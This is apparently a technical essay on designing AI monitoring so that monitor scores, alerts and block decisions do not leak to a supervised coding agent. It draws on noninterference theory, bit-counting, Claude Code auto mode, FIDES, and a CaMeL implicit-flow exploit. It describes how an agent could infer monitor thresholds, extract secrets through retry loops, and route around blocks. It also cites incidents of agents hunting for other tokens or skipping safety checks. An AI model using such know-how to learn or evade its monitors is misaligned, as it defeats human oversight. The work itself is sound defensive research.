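One way to add a limit is to compare only runs in which the released signals are the same. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection and privacy leaks, similarly includes an "allowed leakage function" in its formal account of agents to specify what an output may reveal. For oversight data, that function would return the pauses, endings and block errors. The company could then claim that, for any task, any sequence of agent commands, and any two sets of oversight data that produce the same pauses, endings and block errors, the distributions of what the agent sees over the whole run differ by at most 0.01.

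Rushby also gives a condition that builders can check more easily. Whenever one component can change a storage location that another can read, the policy must permit a direct flow from the first to the second. For the company, this rules out any file, queue or database entry that the monitor model can write and the agent can read. The condition is sufficient only if access checks work properly, so that each component's actions depend only on what it may read and change only what it may write.

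An early method for verifying channel control removed the permitted channels and then proved that the remaining parts were isolated. Rushby reports that later work found this method subtly flawed. The company's search for paths between the alert store and the agent is still a good way to find mistakes, but finding no paths does not prove that they are separated.

### Why no single log can confirm it

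Many security rules can be checked one run at a time. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a rule that forbids a system from writing to the network after reading a file. Anyone with a complete log of a run can see whether it broke the rule.

Noninterference can't be checked by reading a single log, because it depends on what the harness would have returned after a different score. Suppose a log contains the error "not found (last score 82)". If the programmer typed 82 into the message as fixed text, every run produces the same error and the agent learns nothing about the score. Another log might contain just the error "not found", from a harness that leaves out the score only when it is below 70. The agent can then infer that the score was below 70.

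Clarkson and Schneider use the term "hyperproperty" for a requirement on the whole set of a system's possible runs. A limit on average response time across all runs is a simpler example, because one run isn't enough to check whether the system meets it.

In a deterministic system, two logs can disprove noninterference if the agent's commands match but its outputs differ. Matching pairs cannot prove it while any inputs remain untried. When outputs are sampled, even a mismatch may be due to chance, and Li and colleagues point out that a finite sample cannot conclusively show a violation. Paired runs can still provide statistical evidence. For a proof, Clarkson and Schneider describe treating two copies of a system, running side by side, as one larger system. Any form of noninterference that a pair of runs can disprove then becomes a rule that each combined run must satisfy on its own, which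 existing proof methods can handle.

### Losing the guarantee during construction

Engineers often start with a design that leaves some choices open and settle them while writing the program. If the program does only things the design allowed, it keeps every property that applies to individual runs, but it may not keep noninterference. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, the design may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs does not depend on it. A program that always outputs the secret bit stays within the design but leaks the secret every time.

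The same thing could happen in the company's harness. Suppose the design allows the results of two simultaneous tool calls to come back in either order, and a programmer makes the harness return each result as soon as the monitor model has scored it. If suspicious actions take longer to score, the agent can infer from the order which of its calls attracted attention. The design allows both orders, but the program's choice between them now depends on oversight data.

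According to the tutorial *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, it is well known that step-by-step development tends not to preserve security properties. Some properties do survive, though. Clarkson and Schneider show that observational determinism still holds when a program removes some of the behaviours its design allowed, because the design never relied on extra behaviours to hide anything. The company should therefore fix the order of the results in the design, or specify its probabilities and require them to be the same for every score. Splitting one component into several can raise similar problems. *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference* (van der Meyden, 2012) studies these under several definitions of channel control.

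Parts that are secure on their own can also leak when combined. Suppose one component shows the agent a session number drawn at random from 0 to 100. Another shows it a ticket number, which is the session number plus the score, minus 101 if the total exceeds 100. Whatever the score, each number on its own is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100. An agent that sees both can recover the score by subtracting the session number from the ticket number and adding 101 if the result is negative.

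Garby and colleagues found a practical way to extract secrets from CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection. CaMeL tracks labels inside an interpreter, but an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter retries failed attempts. Whether the security policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, which termination-insensitive noninterference permits. The loop lets an attacker ask a different question on each attempt and extract the whole secret bit by bit. A score from 0 to 100 fits in seven bits, so seven attempts would be enough.

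Li and colleagues encountered a related problem when they combined two checks on tool calls. One blocks paths from protected or untrusted data to unsafe actions, and the other determines whether the user's request authorised the call's effects. In the version they tested, the second check's approval can restore a call that the first check blocked, which may undo the separation. Their guarantee of separation therefore applies to a stricter version, in which the final action must leave the path blocked and also pass the second check.

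Some definitions account for systems being combined. One by Focardi and Gorrieri, which Clarkson and Schneider discuss, requires an observer's view to stay the same no matter what other secret-side system runs alongside the original one. A company using a weaker definition should apply it to the assembled system, including the scripts that retry failed calls and restart runs.

### What the agent can still infer

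A system whose monitor is turned off satisfies noninterference, because it has no findings to leak. Noninterference limits only what the agent can learn from the oversight side, so the company needs separate evidence that its monitoring works.

The agent can also draw conclusions from what stays the same between runs. Goguen and Meseguer exclude from their model what users learn outside the system, and they do not address secrets that users infer from information they are allowed to have. An agent that guesses it is being monitored will expect an alert after opening a credentials file. This expectation is equally strong whether the agent's score is 82 or 15, or if nobody is monitoring it, so noninterference holds even when the guess is right.

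The starting state of both runs includes what the model already knows. If the company trains the model on old alerts, a comparison that uses the same trained model in both runs will not detect what the model learned from them.

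## Limiting what blocks, stops and approvals reveal

A monitor can satisfy noninterference only if it cannot intervene, since even a pause changes what the agent sees. Suppose the company starts blocking every action that scores 70 or more, and the coding agent tries to open the credentials file. The agent gets an error if the monitor model scores the action 82, but gets the file if the score is 15. Blocking necessarily creates this difference, so the company needs a weaker property that allows the block to affect the agent but forbids any other influence from the monitor.

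### Noninterference with releases

Sabelfeld and Sands discuss a property called delimited release in *Declassification*. The policy lists the expressions, called escape hatches, through which secret data may leave a program. If any two starting states differ only in their secrets and every escape hatch has the same value in both, an outside observer must see the same results.

In the example system, the escape hatch is the decision to allow an action, block it or end the run. An agent's run has many steps and sampled outputs, so here the condition has to compare probabilities at each step. Let h be everything the agent has done and seen so far, together with all earlier decisions. Let r be the decision on its current action and o what it sees next. For any two sets of oversight data d and d′ that could have led to h and r, the requirement is

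P(o | h, r, d) = P(o | h, r, d′) for every possible observation o.

Scores from 0 to 69 let the action through, and scores from 70 to 100 block it. The agent may learn which range its score is in, but nothing more about the score. It must therefore see the same error whether the score is 82 or 91, and the same result whether the score is 15 or 66.

A test that discards every pair of runs in which a block occurs, on the grounds that the company has permitted the difference, can miss other leaks. Sabelfeld and Sands show that under a rule that excuses any run containing a release, a permitted release can hide an unrelated leak. For example, if the harness prints the number of open alerts ten steps after each block, the test discards exactly the runs that would reveal the bug. The condition above detects the bug because it still compares runs that had the same block.

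Like the channel-control definition, though, the condition does not limit how much the company may put into a decision.

### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands classify release policies by what information leaves, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. A policy that specifies only one of these can fail badly. In their example, a shop may record up to four digits of a card number with each purchase. The policy limits how many digits leave but not who picks them, so an attacker can ask for different digits each time and collect the whole number.

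| Release | What | Who | Where | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Allowed or refused | The blocking rule, set off by the agent's command | The harness's check on each tool call | Before the action runs |
| Stop | The run has ended | The stop control or the reviewer | The signal to the harness | Any time, once per run |
| Request for approval | A person must consent, then yes or no | The monitor asks and the reviewer answers | The harness's check on each tool call | Before the action runs, after a wait |
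| Reviewer's comment | Anything the reviewer writes | The reviewer, then the engineer | The next prompt | After the run |

The comment is the only release in the table whose content has no fixed form, so the company has to control it in the other three ways. It can require a named engineer to pass the comment on, only through the prompt and only after the run has ended.

Permission to release something should also expire quickly. In Kravchenko and colleagues' system, an approval covers one exact tool call and no later ones. The agent runtime described in *Agent libOS* (2026) ties each release to a single use with a fixed sender, destination, content and policy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* leaves out general declassification because the decision to release private data depends so much on the situation that it is better for a person to approve individual calls. These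 systems govern data that an agent sends out, but the same limits suit data sent to the agent, so an engineer who clears a comment for one prompt should not thereby clear it for every later one.

### Counting bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A release with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits.

Suppose a run has 1,000 actions and the monitor can only end it. The monitor can stop the run after any of those actions or never stop it, so there are 1,001 possible outcomes, and the outcome reveals at most log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits. The agent can hardly use this information because it takes no more actions after a stop, but a later run may find the half-finished work, which could show where the earlier run stopped.

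Deciding on each action separately reveals more. If the monitor blocks 2% of actions, each decision carries at most

−0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.141 bits.

If the decisions are independent, 1,000 of them carry up to 141 bits. Any dependence between them lowers the total.

But the 2% is only an assumption about how the agent behaves. An agent that wants to learn the rules can pick commands that seem equally likely to pass or fail, and then each decision carries up to one bit. Limiting the number of blocks gives a bound that holds whatever the agent tries. If the run ends at block number c, the number of possible outcomes is

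N = C(1000, 0) + C(1000, 1) + … + C(1000, c),

where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to pick k actions out of 1,000. With c = 1 this gives the 1,001 outcomes of a single stop.

| What the monitor may do in 1,000 actions | Most that its decisions can reveal |
|---|---|
| Accept or reject the whole run at the end | 1 bit |
| End the run once | 10 bits |
| Block actions, ending the run at the third block | 27 bits |
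| Block actions, ending the run at the 20th block | 138 bits |
| Block 2% of actions, independently | 141 bits |
| Block any number of actions | 1,000 bits |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a limit in Claude Code, a widely used coding agent. In auto mode, a separate model checks risky actions and blocks some of them. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the software hands over to a person, or ends the process if nobody is there to ask. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that auto mode is now Claude Code's default.

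If the agent can see requests for approval, they add a third outcome to success and refusal. Suppose the monitor refers 2% of actions to the reviewer, who refuses half of them. An agent that sees only the refusals gets at most 81 bits from 1,000 actions. If the harness also displays "waiting for approval", the agent learns which of its successful actions the monitor referred, and the maximum rises to 161 bits. The harness can avoid this by holding the call without a message, or by requiring approval for every action of a certain type, whatever score the monitor gives it.

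Free text has no comparably small bound on what it can reveal. A 200-character comment using the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard could carry up to 200 × log₂ 95, or about 1,314 bits. A thousand unrestricted block decisions could carry less.

All these figures cover the content of decisions but not their timing, which can also carry information. They are better for comparing designs than for declaring one safe, because even a small leak can matter. A threshold, like a score, fits in seven bits, and the single bit most useful to an agent may be whether anyone noticed the credentials file. The totals also grow over repeated runs. *MNC* (2026), a study of private communication between agents, found that leakage accumulated over repeated interactions, and that accounting for past releases when choosing the next one reduced it.

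### Choosing how to intervene

Stopping without explanation reveals the least, but a mistaken stop ends a harmless run. Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and found that it blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. If every such mistake ended the run and the mistakes were independent, a run of 1,000 harmless actions would have about a 2% chance of finishing (0.996¹⁰⁰⁰). In auto mode, a false alarm usually leads to just one retry, because the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for another way. A company that prefers silent stops therefore needs much stronger evidence than a score of 70 before it stops a run.

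A fixed refusal message, such as "This action is not permitted", lets the agent carry on but doesn't help it correct an honest mistake, so it may keep making the same one. In the experiments in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, the agent repeatedly attempted actions that broke the policy in most failed runs. An agent that knew the policies completed up to 9% more tasks without human help than one that did not, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions. Those policies guarded against prompt injection, but an agent that doesn't know a monitor's rules would probably waste effort in the same way. Kravchenko and colleagues return a list of possible remedies with each refusal, which is useful for ordinary permissions but would reveal far too much if the refusal were based on a suspicion score.

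Choosing each reason from a short fixed list is a reasonable compromise. With four possible messages, each block reveals at most two more bits, or 40 bits over 20 blocks. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) takes this approach to releases in general, with trusted code that issues only narrow values such as an item from a fixed list, a hash (a short code computed from data) or an approval identifier. Plain hashes are unsafe for oversight data, because an agent that receives the hash of a score can hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matches.

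Delaying the decision can reveal even less. The engineer reviews the agent's finished fix before it enters the company's code, so the company can let a suspicious run finish and then reject the fix. The agent, or a later run that learns of the rejection, gets one bit and cannot tell which action caused it. This works only for harm that the company can still undo, which excludes sending credentials outside the network. If the length of the delay depends on the score, the delay also reveals information about the score. The company should not use the rejection as a training signal either, because that could teach later versions of the model what the monitor looks for.

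The remaining design disguises refusals as ordinary failures, for instance by returning "connection timed out" for a blocked upload. This still reveals much of the information. Suppose 2% of actions meet a disguised refusal and another 3% fail for ordinary reasons. An agent that sees a failure can be only 40% sure that it was refused, but the maximum information revealed over 1,000 independent actions falls only from 141 bits to about 93. Even this reduction requires disguised refusals to look exactly like real failures, and a retry can expose them because many real timeouts clear up by themselves.

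Disguising a block as an ordinary error also encourages the behaviour that the company is trying to prevent, because agents treat errors as obstacles to get around. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Another agent retried a failed deployment with an option that skipped the safety check. A plain refusal can at least include an instruction not to look for a way around it, as auto mode's refusals do.

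The disguise is also a lie that the agent will pass on to the engineer, who will spend the afternoon looking for a server fault that does not exist. Agents that come to expect faked errors will also have reason to distrust real ones. An evaluator running a short test on an agent already under suspicion might accept these problems, but the company with the coding agent shouldn't.

Much of the conflict between secrecy and usefulness disappears if blocks enforce rules that the agent already has. If the prompt says "Do not open credentials files" and the harness enforces exactly that, the error can quote the rule in full. The decision depends only on the command and a public rule, so it releases no oversight data and needs no exception in the policy. The error also lets the agent correct honest mistakes at once. The monitor model's scores go to the reviewer, who can end the run, and are not shown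 to the agent. An agent can look for loopholes in a public rule, and the monitor is meant to detect this.

### Reviewing a release point

Wherever oversight data can reach the agent, a reviewer should find out who can trigger its release, what values the release can emit, and whether the agent can influence it. Claude Code's hooks are a good example. These are scripts or other checks that run at set points in a session and can block a tool call.

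According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a user's settings, a project's repository, plug-ins and skills can all define hooks. The company's repository is on the agent's side of the boundary, so release code does not belong there. Administrators can restrict a session to centrally managed hooks, which users and projects cannot switch off.

The list of possible values has to include accidental ones. When a script blocks a call in the simplest way, by exiting with code 2, the model receives the script's path followed by its error text. If the path is inside the project directory, it shows the agent where to read the rule. If the script crashes, the action may go through. If the company has chosen to block on failure instead, the model receives the crash's error output. A hook can also add up to 10,000 characters of context, and Claude Code saves anything longer to a file that the model can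 open.

Stop messages can also reveal reasons to the model. Anthropic describes the field that holds the reason for a stop as a message to the user, but its text stays in the conversation, and the model sees it if the conversation continues. In Command Code, another coding tool, a field with the same name never goes to the model, according to the *Hooks Reference*. A company that switches from Command Code to Anthropic's tool could therefore start leaking its reasons even if its scripts stay the same.

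Limiting a release to a few possible values does not show that each value is legitimate. Garby and colleagues make this point about FIDES, an earlier defence for agents, which can let yes-or-no values and short lists through because they can carry so little information. On a given run, nobody can tell whether such a value was the intended release or a leak in the same form. The oversight side should therefore record which rule produced each block.

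The hardest part of the review is determining whether the agent can influence the release, since its own command triggers each block. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic) calls declassification robust if an attacker cannot change its behaviour to distinguish two sets of secrets that it otherwise could not. Score-based blocks do not meet this definition. An agent that only runs harmless tests sees the same results whether the threshold is 50 or 70, but if it tries an action scoring 60, it is blocked under only one of them.

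Myers and colleagues describe the same problem in a shop that sells information, where the customer must be able to choose what to buy. Their solution, qualified robustness, lets the program explicitly endorse the customer's choice, and the analysis then treats that choice as if it could have been anything. For the company, that means endorsing only the agent's choice of command, so the agent must not be able to influence the threshold, the wording of the error or whether the check runs. An error that quoted the suspicious part of a command would fail this review, because the agent could vary the command and work out the rule by elimination.

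Specifying which paths information may take does not remove the need to limit what those paths reveal. Myers and colleagues describe an attack in which someone feeds a password checker a secret other than the password and learns from the answer whether that secret matches a guess. A typical channel-control policy allows this attack because everything still passes through the permitted component.

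An agent can also influence the monitor's decision through what the monitor reads. In auto mode, the monitor is a model that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the monitor into a bad decision.

Even then, the limit on blocks has to carry over across restarts. Otherwise an agent can keep asking questions, as the retry loop around CaMeL allowed. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, an independent guide, reports that Claude Code resets its counts to zero when a person approves an action after the limit, so the 138-bit bound starts over each time. The company should keep its own count on the oversight side, covering every restart and every helper agent working on the same task.

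## Tracking labels through the agent's context and tools

Fixed error messages and a limit on blocks control only what the company chooses to release. They don't stop an alert from reaching the agent by accident, for instance in a search result. Taint tracking can catch such accidents while the agent is running. It labels data and carries the labels along as programs copy, combine or use the data. The harness can then decide what to let through based on where the data came from, without having to recognise an alert by its wording.

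### Labelling, joining and checking

Taint tracking in an agent has four steps:

1. Label each source. Text from the alert store is secret and trusted, and output from the container is public and untrusted.
2. Join labels when data are combined. A tool's result gets the join of the labels of its arguments and of everything the tool may have read. Anything the tool may have written gets the same label.
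3. Raise the label of the context when text enters it. The new label is the join of the old label and the text's label, and everything the model writes from then on carries it.
4. Check labels before each sensitive operation, then allow it, refuse it or ask a person.

Most agent systems that track labels were built to defend against prompt injection and data theft, so their sensitive operations are tool calls that send data out or change something. For example, a user's agent may read a confidential email as long as it doesn't forward it to the wrong person. Oversight data need an earlier check, because once a score is in the context, the model has seen it, and refusing a later tool call won't change that. The company should therefore treat adding text to the context as the sensitive operation and never let secret data into the agent's context.

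This means the company doesn't have to track secrets through the agent's own model, but it still has to track them through every tool that supplies the agent with text. Shell commands are especially awkward because each one appears to the harness as a single tool call, so the harness must treat the output as possibly affected by any file the command could open.

### An alert in the search results

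Suppose the coding agent has a tool that searches the company's tickets and documents, and someone has connected the alert dashboard to the same search index. The agent searches for "deployment credentials". The index holds three matches: a setup guide, a ticket written by a customer, and the alert about the credentials file, with its score of 82.

| Step | Label of the data | Decision |
|---|---|---|
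| The alert store saves the alert | Secret, trusted | Allow |
| The indexer copies the alert into the search index | Secret, trusted | Allow only if the index keeps the label |
| The agent sends its query to the search tool | Public, untrusted | Allow |
| The tool compares the query with every entry and ranks the matches | Secret, untrusted | Allow inside the tool |
| The tool returns the ranked list for the agent's context, which is public and untrusted | Secret, untrusted | Refuse |

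The harness should refuse at the last step, before it copies the list into the prompt. Under the company's policy, alerts should not reach the harness at all, so the refusal is also a sign that somebody has connected two things that should be separate. The reviewer should hear about it.

Removing the alert and passing on the other two results may still leak information, because the rest of the list may depend on the alert. Many search engines give more weight to words that are rare across the whole index, so a batch of alerts about credentials can change the order of the ordinary documents. If the tool also displays "1 result withheld", the agent can find the score by searching for "score 81", then "score 82", and watching for the message. The company should give the agent a separate index that contains no oversight data. The search tool then reads nothing secret, so its results are public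 without any filtering.

If the harness had no check and the list entered the agent's context, the context would become secret and untrusted. The agent's next shell command would have the same labels. Because the container is public, the harness would have to refuse the command, and the run could not usefully continue.

Clearing the agent's context removes the label, because the text that caused it is gone. In the formal model of Garby and colleagues, a program can clear a conversation, or ask a question in a temporary copy that it then discards. The answer from the copy keeps its label, but the original conversation is unaffected. Any file the agent wrote after reading the alert still carries the secret label, as does anything it saved for a later session.

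### Why labels spread

In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow labels through assignments. If the program adds a and b, the sum gets the labels of both, and a variable never combined with either keeps its own. *RTBAS* (2025), a defence against prompt injection and privacy leaks, points out that taint tracking was designed for this kind of structured source code, where dependencies are explicit.

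A language model has no such assignments to follow. Bhattarai and Vu note that a model processes an attacker's text and its legitimate instructions through the same attention mechanism, which lets each new piece of text draw on all the earlier ones. The model also processes the markers that separate the operator's text from the user's as text.

An agent's output can depend on an alert without repeating any of its words. For example, an agent that has read its score might choose a less conspicuous command. Nobody can rule this out by inspecting the output, so the safe label for anything the model writes is the join of the labels on everything in its context.

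Labels spread quickly under this rule. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has asked about them. The label on each email lists who may read it. Once the agent has read both, its reply may go only to

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

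The agent can't answer Marco without asking Alex first, even if the reply would say only that the figures aren't ready.

Microsoft researchers tested label checks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks. Adding the checks to a plain agent cut the share of tasks it completed in the Slack messaging environment from 93% to 20%, with no attacks taking place. Most of these tasks involve reading a message someone else wrote, which makes the context untrusted, so the checks block most later actions. Garby and colleagues report that turning on the policy checks in CaMeL, another defence, halves the number of banking tasks it completes.

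A less cautious approach is to estimate which messages influenced an answer, then have the model answer again with only those messages in its context. The second answer can carry a less restrictive label because the model did not see the other messages. But the choice of messages could depend on the ones left out, so some information from them may still leak. *RTBAS* asks the user to confirm a tool call when it cannot ensure that the call is safe. That works for a user's own email, but it would not work for oversight data if the person asked were the engineer using the agent, since the question would reveal the finding.

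### How FIDES keeps data out of the context

FIDES, which researchers at Microsoft built in 2025, slows the spread of labels by hiding restricted data from the model. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each part with the label of the context. If a part would raise the context's label, FIDES stores it separately and gives the model only a variable name, such as "#read_emails_0". The other parts enter the context without changing its label.

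The model can use a variable without reading it. If a user asks the agent to post the latest three emails in Slack, the model requests the emails, receives a variable, and passes the variable's name to the tool that posts messages. FIDES inserts the text just before the call. The decision to post the message came from a trusted context, but the text is untrusted, so FIDES gives them different labels. A policy can require that the tool and the recipient be trusted but allow untrusted text in the message.

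When a model has to read the data, FIDES provides a second, isolated model. The main model sends it a question and the names of some variables, and FIDES puts the answer into another variable. The main model can also inspect a variable's contents, but this raises the label of its context.

The main model can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no, or to an item from a list. Constrained decoding enforces this by preventing the isolated model from writing anything outside the set format. FIDES also records the format in the label, so a policy can allow short answers but refuse free text.

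Suppose a user asks the agent to create a calendar event if any of three emails contains a meeting request. The isolated model reads the emails and returns "yes". This one bit of information from the emails is all the main model sees when it plans the rest of the task. The main model then calls the isolated model to extract the details into another variable and passes that variable to the calendar tool.

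The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, in four simulated working environments. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, averaged over five runs. GPT-4o and o1 are older OpenAI models, and o1 is better at reasoning.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, GPT-4o, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Plain agent, GPT-4o, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
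| FIDES, GPT-4o, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| FIDES, o1, with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Travel is the exception for the plain agent because many Travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context as long as nothing confidential leaves. FIDES did worse on Travel with GPT-4o, which often used variables incorrectly. The better model removed most of that gap, so the gap would probably be even smaller with current models.

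The researchers tested security by pairing each task with every attack in its environment. The attacks succeeded 152 times against the plain agent and 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks switched off, excluding cases that AgentDojo misjudged. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent. The checks therefore provide the security, and the variables let the agent complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise block.

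The result of zero successful attacks depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so no attack could arrive with a trusted label. They also left constrained decoding out of these tests. They created variables only for untrusted data, not for confidential data, so the results provide little evidence about whether the system can hide secrets from the main model, as the company would want.

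A variable also reveals that hidden data exists. The researchers tested another, simpler agent that could pass variables to tools but never look inside them. In one run, the user asked it to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The agent could not read the messages, but it could see how many variables came back for each channel, and it picked the channel whose list was empty. In a banking task, it identified a New Year's gift in a statement with hidden descriptions, because only one payment was dated 1 January.

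Those shortcuts did no harm, but the same thing would happen with oversight data. If a search returned a variable called "#search_0.alert_score", the agent would learn that an alert existed, and it could count the alerts by counting such variables. Hiding results in variables is therefore no substitute for a separate search index.

### From research system to product

FIDES began as a research system in which the people running the benchmark assigned the labels. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) released it as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Code that runs after each tool call examines the labels, hides untrusted content and updates the context's label. Code that runs before the next call enforces the policy. The company could add its own check to the code that runs after each call, to reject an alert before the model sees it.

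The other main change is that programs can now pass labels to each other. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Microsoft puts labels in the protocol's existing metadata fields. GitHub's MCP server can label files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, has an experimental setting that keeps a label for the agent's context and attaches it to each tool call. The setting enforces policies only for some of GitHub's tools and does not yet support other MCP servers.

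Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels for servers that supply none. Someone has to write a description of each tool's output and a function that computes the output's label, and then choose or write a policy. Microsoft also suggests a cruder method that needs no such function. It assumes every argument may flow into the result, and marks results as private if the tool requires a login and as untrusted if it reads from the open world.

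These labels cannot express the company's policy. Microsoft's documentation lists public, private and user-identity labels for confidentiality, all of which concern the people who may see the data. A private repository might contain both the product's code and the monitor's instructions, and both would get the same label, although the agent needs the code and must not see the instructions. The company has to add a label that means "secret from the agent" and make sure that every client enforces it, because a client that doesn't support these labels can still use the server and will ignore them.

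Prudentia, the agent in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, builds on FIDES by giving the model the label of its context and the policy for each tool. Prudentia can then ask the user to endorse a piece of hidden data before revealing it. In the paper's example, a harmless email might contain a to-do list of ten items that each require a consequential action. A user who endorses the email answers one question instead of approving ten separate calls. Before revealing any hidden data, Prudentia must also explain why it needs to do so and list the calls it plans to make next.

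This openness suits prompt injection, where the agent and its user are on the same side. But a coding agent that could see labels on oversight data would know which parts of the system produced findings about it. The company should therefore tell the agent only about the policies for its own task.

### Strong integrity, weaker secrecy

FIDES makes different promises about untrusted data and secret data, and the difference matters when a company reuses it for oversight.

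For integrity, the strict policy allows a consequential tool call only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted. The choice takes the label of the context, which covers everything that could have influenced the model. If two runs differ only in untrusted data, and those data stay hidden in variables, the model sees the same context and makes the same choices in both. If the model reads one of those variables, its context becomes untrusted and the policy blocks consequential calls in both runs. Untrusted data therefore cannot influence which consequential calls go ahead, which is a form of noninterference.

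This argument assumes that nobody has allowed exceptions for short answers, and it applies to a particular program. Garby and colleagues note that the noninterference theorem for FIDES covers one agent loop, which can use any tools but has a fixed control structure. An engineer who adds a second loop around it can't assume that the theorem still holds.

For confidentiality, FIDES guarantees only explicit secrecy, which restricts direct copying of secrets but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. Take one particular sequence of tool calls, and let g be the combined effect of those calls on the stored data. The requirement is that, for any two starting sets of data d₁ and d₂,

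if d₁ and d₂ have the same public values, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) have the same public values.

The definition applies the same sequence g to both sets of data, so it doesn't cover cases where different secrets would have led the agent to choose a different sequence.

Suppose an AI assistant on the oversight side reads the alerts and maintains a ticket that the coding agent can see. The assistant changes the ticket's title to "Review needed" if any score is 70 or more, and to "No action" otherwise. Both titles are fixed public text, so each call, taken alone, writes the same words whatever the scores are and satisfies explicit secrecy. But the coding agent can learn whether an alert exists by reading the title.

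Information that travels through a choice in this way is called an implicit flow. FIDES allows such flows because preventing them would mean forbidding nearly every tool that writes public data once the agent had called a tool that reads secrets. It also assumes a deterministic model and excludes side channels such as timing. This is a reasonable compromise for a business assistant. An oversight assistant has little need to write anywhere that the coding agent can read, so the company should adopt the stricter rule and ban such writes altogether.

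The usual policy for sending data causes another problem. In FIDES's tests, the agent could send a message if all its recipients were allowed to read it, or if the decision to send it was made in a trusted context. The second condition assumes that an agent that has read only trusted data is doing what its user wants. Microsoft's published sample policy for Teams messages has the same structure and checks the context first.

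Oversight data are trusted as well as secret. An assistant that had read only alerts would therefore have a trusted context, and this policy would let it post the alerts in a channel that the coding agent reads. The company needs a policy that checks the recipients every time, even when the context is trusted. FIDES can enforce such a policy, but its tests used one for only a single tool, which adds people to calendar events.

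### A branch that never runs

CaMeL, the defence that Garby and colleagues examined, goes further than FIDES in tracking implicit flows. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program for the task, while a separate model with no tools reads untrusted data. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and tracks labels through it, including its conditions. If the program sends an email only when an account balance exceeds a threshold, the interpreter treats the sending itself as secret and blocks it.

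The tracking fails when a condition changes a variable instead of sending something. CaMeL raises the variable's label only if the program actually makes the change. Garby and colleagues exploit this using Denning's point that data can flow through an instruction that never runs. A program of this kind looks like this:

```
temp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: temp = False
if temp: rich = False
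if rich: send_email()
```

The table follows the two possible cases. Both variables start out true and public.

| Line | Balance above the threshold | Balance at or below it |
|---|---|---|
| if balance > threshold: temp = False | Runs; temp is false and secret | Skipped; temp is true and public |
| if temp: rich = False | Skipped; rich is true and public | Runs; rich is false and public |
| if rich: send_email() | The email is sent | No email |

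By the last line, "rich" is true exactly when the balance is above the threshold, but its label is public in both cases, so the interpreter allows the email. The label was not raised in the first case because the assignment that would have raised it did not run, and a tracker that follows only the current run cannot label an assignment it never reaches. If the balance were a score and the threshold 70, the agent could learn from the email whether the monitor had raised an alert.

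One repair is to stop the program before a secret condition can change a public variable. In the example, the program would halt at the third line whenever the balance was above the threshold. An observer could still learn one bit from whether the program stopped, but the program could no longer continue with a secret labeled as public.

Garby and colleagues apply the same rule to a model's context. In their demonstration, a program instructs a model to remember that x is false. If a secret value is true, the program then instructs the model to set x to true. In either case, it then prompts the model for x. Their interpreter blocks the second instruction because the decision to send it depended on the secret, even though its wording contains no secret.

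Builders of harnesses could easily leak a score to the agent without putting the score in the prompt. Suppose the harness adds "Please double-check your last step" to the prompt whenever a score reaches 70. An engineer who searched the prompt for scores and alerts would find nothing wrong, but the agent can infer from the sentence's presence that it has been flagged. The rule therefore has to cover the decision to add text as well as the text itself.

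Garby and colleagues found a retry loop around CaMeL that lets an attacker extract a secret bit by bit. The interpreter may label every variable correctly, but the labels don't cover the signal to the loop that the policy blocked an attempt.

More broadly, they argue that a guarantee covers only the information flows that the system tracks. CaMeL's designers did not claim a soundness proof and described formalisation as a "crucial direction" for further work. Garby and colleagues prove a termination-insensitive guarantee for every program in their calculus. A company that wraps any of these systems in its own scripts should check whether the scripts can detect a refusal, a crash or a timeout, and whether they pass that information to the agent.

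### Inferring influence from the logs

Tracking every possible influence labels far too much data, while tracking only direct copies misses much of what influences the agent. NeuroTaint, which Cai, Tang and colleagues presented in *Ghost in the Agent* (April 2026), tries to work out from the logs of a run what actually influenced the agent. Someone first lists the sources, such as web searches, and the sinks, which are sensitive operations such as sending an email. NeuroTaint then examines the user's prompts, the model's written reasoning, the tool calls and the agent's use of memory.

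For each sink, NeuroTaint looks for signs that a source affected it, starting with the cheapest test:

- It adds a unique code to the source text and checks whether the code turns up in the tool call.
- It measures how many characters the two texts share in the same order. A match covering at least 15% of the shorter text normally counts.
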